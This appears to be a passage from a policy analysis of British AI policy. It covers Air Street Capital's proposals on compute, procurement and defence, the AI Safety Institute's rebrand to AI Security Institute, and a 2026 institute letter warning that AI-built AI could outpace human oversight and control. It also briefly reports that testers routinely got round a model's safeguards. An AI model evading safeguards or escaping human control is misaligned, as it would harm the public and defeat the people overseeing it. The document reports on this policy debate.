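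AISI's published results suggest that none of this has made it soft on the labs. Joint British and American tests found that users could "routinely" get round the safeguards on a version of Claude, and AISI's later findings on GPT-6 Astra were unflattering to OpenAI. But outsiders can't compare what AISI publishes with what it holds back. Irving told TIME that AISI wants to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this is hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

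Air Street treated the labs' cooperation as an achievement and did not ask what would happen if it stopped. Yet it had a reason to worry, since it observed in its January 2025 essay that successful companies are swayed by the political climate. Most of the leading labs are American, and the American political climate changed in 2026. Citing The Telegraph, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported in October that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models.

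A British law might not have solved that problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested making access to models a condition of doing business in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. That could work on a company reluctant to share its models, but a company whose own government had forbidden sharing would have to defy that ban or leave the UK market.

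## What did Air Street want instead, and how far have governments moved that way?

Air Street wanted the government to invest in computing power and defence, buy more from start-ups, open up public data and check what it was getting for its technology spending. Britain has since moved a good way in that direction on defence, some way on computing and much less on procurement. On safety, ministers moved closer to Air Street's position in 2025 and then away from it in late 2026.

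Almost none of this programme was about the institutes. In 2023 Air Street wanted the UK to help build a model evaluation industry. In the summer of 2024, the new Labour government asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for AI and growth, and Air Street Press made a submission. *Rediscovering the UK's AI ambition* does not mention AISI. It describes building regulatory capacity as crucial work but leaves the details to others. Air Street praised AISI in January 2025 and proposed no changes. It never suggested closing the institute to pay for something else, and AISI's £66 million a year would not have paid for much of what Air Street wanted.

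### The programme

After the March 2024 Budget, Air Street Press published seven demands. It thought the government wanted a future in science and technology that required little upfront money, no institutional change and no risk. A 2023 Air Street Press essay had mocked the same attitude as belief in an "AI Fairy", a mythical creature that would somehow apply the latest research to decades-old public services.

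Air Street's first demand was for much more public computing power. Training large AI models takes thousands of specialised chips called GPUs. In his Air Street Press notes for the Lords, Benaich supported the goals of the National Compute Strategy but thought it was too small. It aimed for 3,000 GPUs, when some corporate labs already had ten times that.

Air Street also wanted the machines open to young start-ups as well as academics, with a very short application. A start-up often needs a burst of computing to find out whether an idea deserves a bigger training run, and months is too long to wait for that. Air Street accepted that some of the capacity would go to projects that failed. To save time, it suggested judging applicants by outside evidence such as their publications, though this would be hard on founders who had never published.

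Air Street Press argued that the government should buy from start-ups and mostly stop investing in them. It thought officials were bad at picking companies, and that a company that still needed the state as a shareholder after its early funding rounds had probably failed to find a market. But selling to the state could take well over a year and often led only to a small pilot. The Ministry of Defence had made things worse by lowering the threshold for ministerial approval of spending from £2 million to £50,000.

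Air Street's alternative was a tournament. Start-ups would test early versions of a product against each other, and the weakest would drop out after each round. The government would pay companies according to how far they got and give the winner a real contract lasting several years. This seems a sensible way to buy something new, like a drone, when nobody yet knows the best design, but it would be less useful for a payroll system. Air Street also pointed out that government spending is about 45% of GDP, but this overstates how much companies could win, because much of that money goes on pensions, benefits and salaries.

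Air Street argued for opening up government data so that start-ups could use it to build tools for public services. It acknowledged that this would take a lot of work. People in UK policy circles often quoted a valuation of £9.6 billion for NHS data, but Air Street Press noted that the figure left out the cost of cleaning the data. AI researchers working with the NHS had told the firm that they spent the first months of any project getting permission, obtaining the data and tidying it up.

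Air Street's biggest complaint about the 2024 Budget was defence. The Treasury planned to cut defence capital spending from £20.3 billion in 2022-23 to £18.9 billion in 2024-25, about 7%, during a war in Europe. The UK's drone squadron had not run a test since 2020 because it lacked money. Air Street partly blamed British culture. An investor with insight into UK policy had argued at a conference on AI and national security that people in Britain think it "cool" to be sober about technology, and Air Street Press believed this attitude made policymakers complacent.

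Air Street's last demand was the line-by-line review of technology funding. This is the vaguest part of the programme, because Air Street did not explain how a reviewer would tell builders from lobbyists.

Some of the other proposals would have helped firms like Air Street. It wanted lighter compliance rules for venture funds, and for the state-owned British Business Bank to back solo investors such as Benaich, who were not eligible at the time. But Air Street also said in its submission that managers with a track record over one or two funds should not need government support, which would probably have ruled him out.

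### What governments have done

Clifford's work led to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, published in January 2025. Ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations, according to The Stack's *Keir Starmer wants to unleash AI on UK plc*. Clifford wanted the state to own the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs by 2030, more than thirty times the target Benaich had complained about. The government's response did not firmly commit to that number. It promised a National Data Library but gave few details.

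Progress on procurement has been slower. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge found that the UK was putting money into AI infrastructure and research without linking its industrial strategy to what the government buys. It recommended making the government an "anchor customer" for British AI, which is close to what Air Street had asked for. In April 2026 the government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, yet big American technology companies hold an estimated £8 billion of government contracts, according to UKTN's *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026). If the fund buys stakes in start-ups, it is using the method Air Street trusted least.

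Defence policy has moved furthest towards what Air Street wanted. Air Street had told the government's Strategic Defence Review that AI should be an organising principle of modern warfare and that start-ups should compete on equal terms with traditional suppliers. Air Street Press' *Britain's Defence Strategy* said the review, published in June 2025, took major steps in this direction, but warned that "ambition is cheap". The funding that followed includes £4 billion for autonomy and £400 million a year for a new innovation unit, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* from CSIS, an American think tank. The paper also describes a £900 million framework that has put 26 suppliers under contract to provide AI decision support to the army, though not all of them are necessarily start-ups.

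Air Street made submissions on both the AI plan and the defence review, but the government consulted others too. There is no good evidence that Air Street's advice changed either document. The war in Ukraine, which Air Street repeatedly cited, is a much more obvious reason for Britain to buy drones.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah.

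AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on a range of crime and security issues. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether open (free for anyone to download) or closed. AISI would no longer cover bias and freedom of speech, which his department would handle through other programmes. AISI's old test of the career advice a model gave richer and poorer teenagers would probably not fit the new remit.

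Most of the rest of AISI's work stayed the same. It would still study chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. Kyle also kept its work on the risk that a model causes harm without any criminal directing it, writing that "we cannot afford to ignore" this. AISI still had no legal powers.

Politico, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, noticed smaller changes on AISI's website, which had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and no longer gave "public accountability" as a reason for testing models. The government's announcement, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, said the institute would boost public confidence in AI, which would drive uptake and economic growth. That sounds more like Air Street than the founding document did, but the government was using it to justify the same tests.

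Air Street does not seem to have commented on the new name. Air Street Press' next newsletter, *The State of AI* (2025), covered the Paris AI summit, which took place a few days before the announcement, but did not mention AISI. Benaich wrote that he "loved" the summit speech by JD Vance, the US vice president, who said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He then repeated his usual requests to European governments, including faster procurement with large budgets for new players.

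That October, Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) expressed more concern about safety. It found that some labs had missed their own safety deadlines or quietly dropped testing protocols, and that outside safety organisations had annual budgets smaller than the leading labs' combined daily spending. These concerns are inconsistent with the view that safety gets too much attention, and they fit Air Street's praise for AISI better than its applause for Vance.

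### What others made of the new name

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, was disappointed by AISI's rebrand for a different reason from most critics. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. She thought the new name achieved little, since the institute had always focused mainly on extreme risks. Air Street shared her enthusiasm for adoption but never asked AISI to promote it. A body that both promoted and tested AI would have a reason to test it leniently, a problem Bhatti's statement did not address.

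Safety advocates disagreed about whether AISI's new focus would weaken its safety work. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy feared that AISI would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator and neglect those caused by malfunctioning systems. It compared this to worrying about who flies an aeroplane but not about whether the aeroplane is safe. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, saw the new name mainly as an attempt to please Donald Trump, but argued that dropping work on bias would let AISI concentrate on catastrophic and existential risks.

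Transformer was more accurate. Hogarth said at the time of the announcement that AISI still took seriously the problem of keeping control of AGI-like systems, and Kyle's letter confirmed this. The aeroplane comparison would have been a good objection if AISI's remit had been narrower.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, worried about military use. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, pointed to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to frontier models being declared safe before they were ready. These models have security flaws, and an enemy might extract sensitive training data from them. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

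This conflicts with Air Street's wish for the armed forces to field new technology "at software speed". Air Street was right that slow procurement can leave soldiers with bad equipment. But if Khlaaf is right about the flaws, buying faster would put them into weapons and command systems sooner. AISI has not met her condition, since it still depends on the labs for access.

### The American version

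The US institute changed more. In January 2025, Air Street Press predicted that the incoming Trump administration was unlikely to be "overly-concerned with safety". The institute's head, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon afterwards, which many people took as a sign of a new policy, according to Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025).

On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson, in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute*, reported that it would concentrate on national security risks and on preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Opposing other countries' rules was a new job for the American institute, whereas Britain's kept its mission and lost some topics.

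### Tester or regulator?

In February 2025 the British government still planned to give AISI's tests some legal force. Transformer reported that Kyle had told The Times the labs' voluntary agreements would become mandatory. At the end of March, Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, told an MP that the government still intended to legislate on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

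By July the government had backed away from the promise. When an MP asked about statutory powers for AISI, Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd, another minister, gave much the same answer in October to a question about binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both exchanges. The ministers' position is the 2023 government policy that Air Street had defended.

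The pressure returned in 2026. Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister in June, and Andy Burnham succeeded him that summer. In September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested. AISI has no duty to publish everything it learns, so it matters if MPs struggle to meet its staff.

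In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose. She described it as keeping Britain in touch with the US and China but "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. AISI might lose some of the labs' goodwill if it were given legal powers.

### The letter to Burnham

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave their warning on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

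The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They feared that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They said they were highly uncertain about this, and about whether AI could ever build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

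AISI explained the problem in a *Technical primer* published alongside the letter. According to the primer, AI agents at the labs now write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The danger is a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research and the research produces better AI, leaving less time to test each model and build safeguards. AISI added that progress could also slow down.

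The letter had firmer evidence on cyber attacks. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time was under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Air Street had described a similar trend in its own 2025 report, which said that cyber capabilities were doubling every five months.

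Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could be because victims had become better at spotting AI or more willing to report it. But the Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a serious attack, and the government suspected that the attackers had used AI tools. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

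In 2023 Benaich objected to heavy regulation based on hypothetical future risks. A complete loss of control is still hypothetical, and the directors did not claim otherwise. But the labs already use AI to build AI, so a government can now measure some of what it could only guess at in 2023.

Burnham called AISI "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak with founding it. He proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and AI that serves the public good. The independent experts doing the checks might work inside the labs. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027.

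The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. This is a notable change, because AISI's founding document said it would not decide what the rules should be. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on the opportunities and risks of AI. Air Street had asked in 2024 for technology policy to involve the whole government, though it probably did not expect a safety scare to prompt this.

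The announcement gave AISI no legal powers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, asked him whether the labs would really go along with the four principles. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people in that world had told him "intervention is needed".
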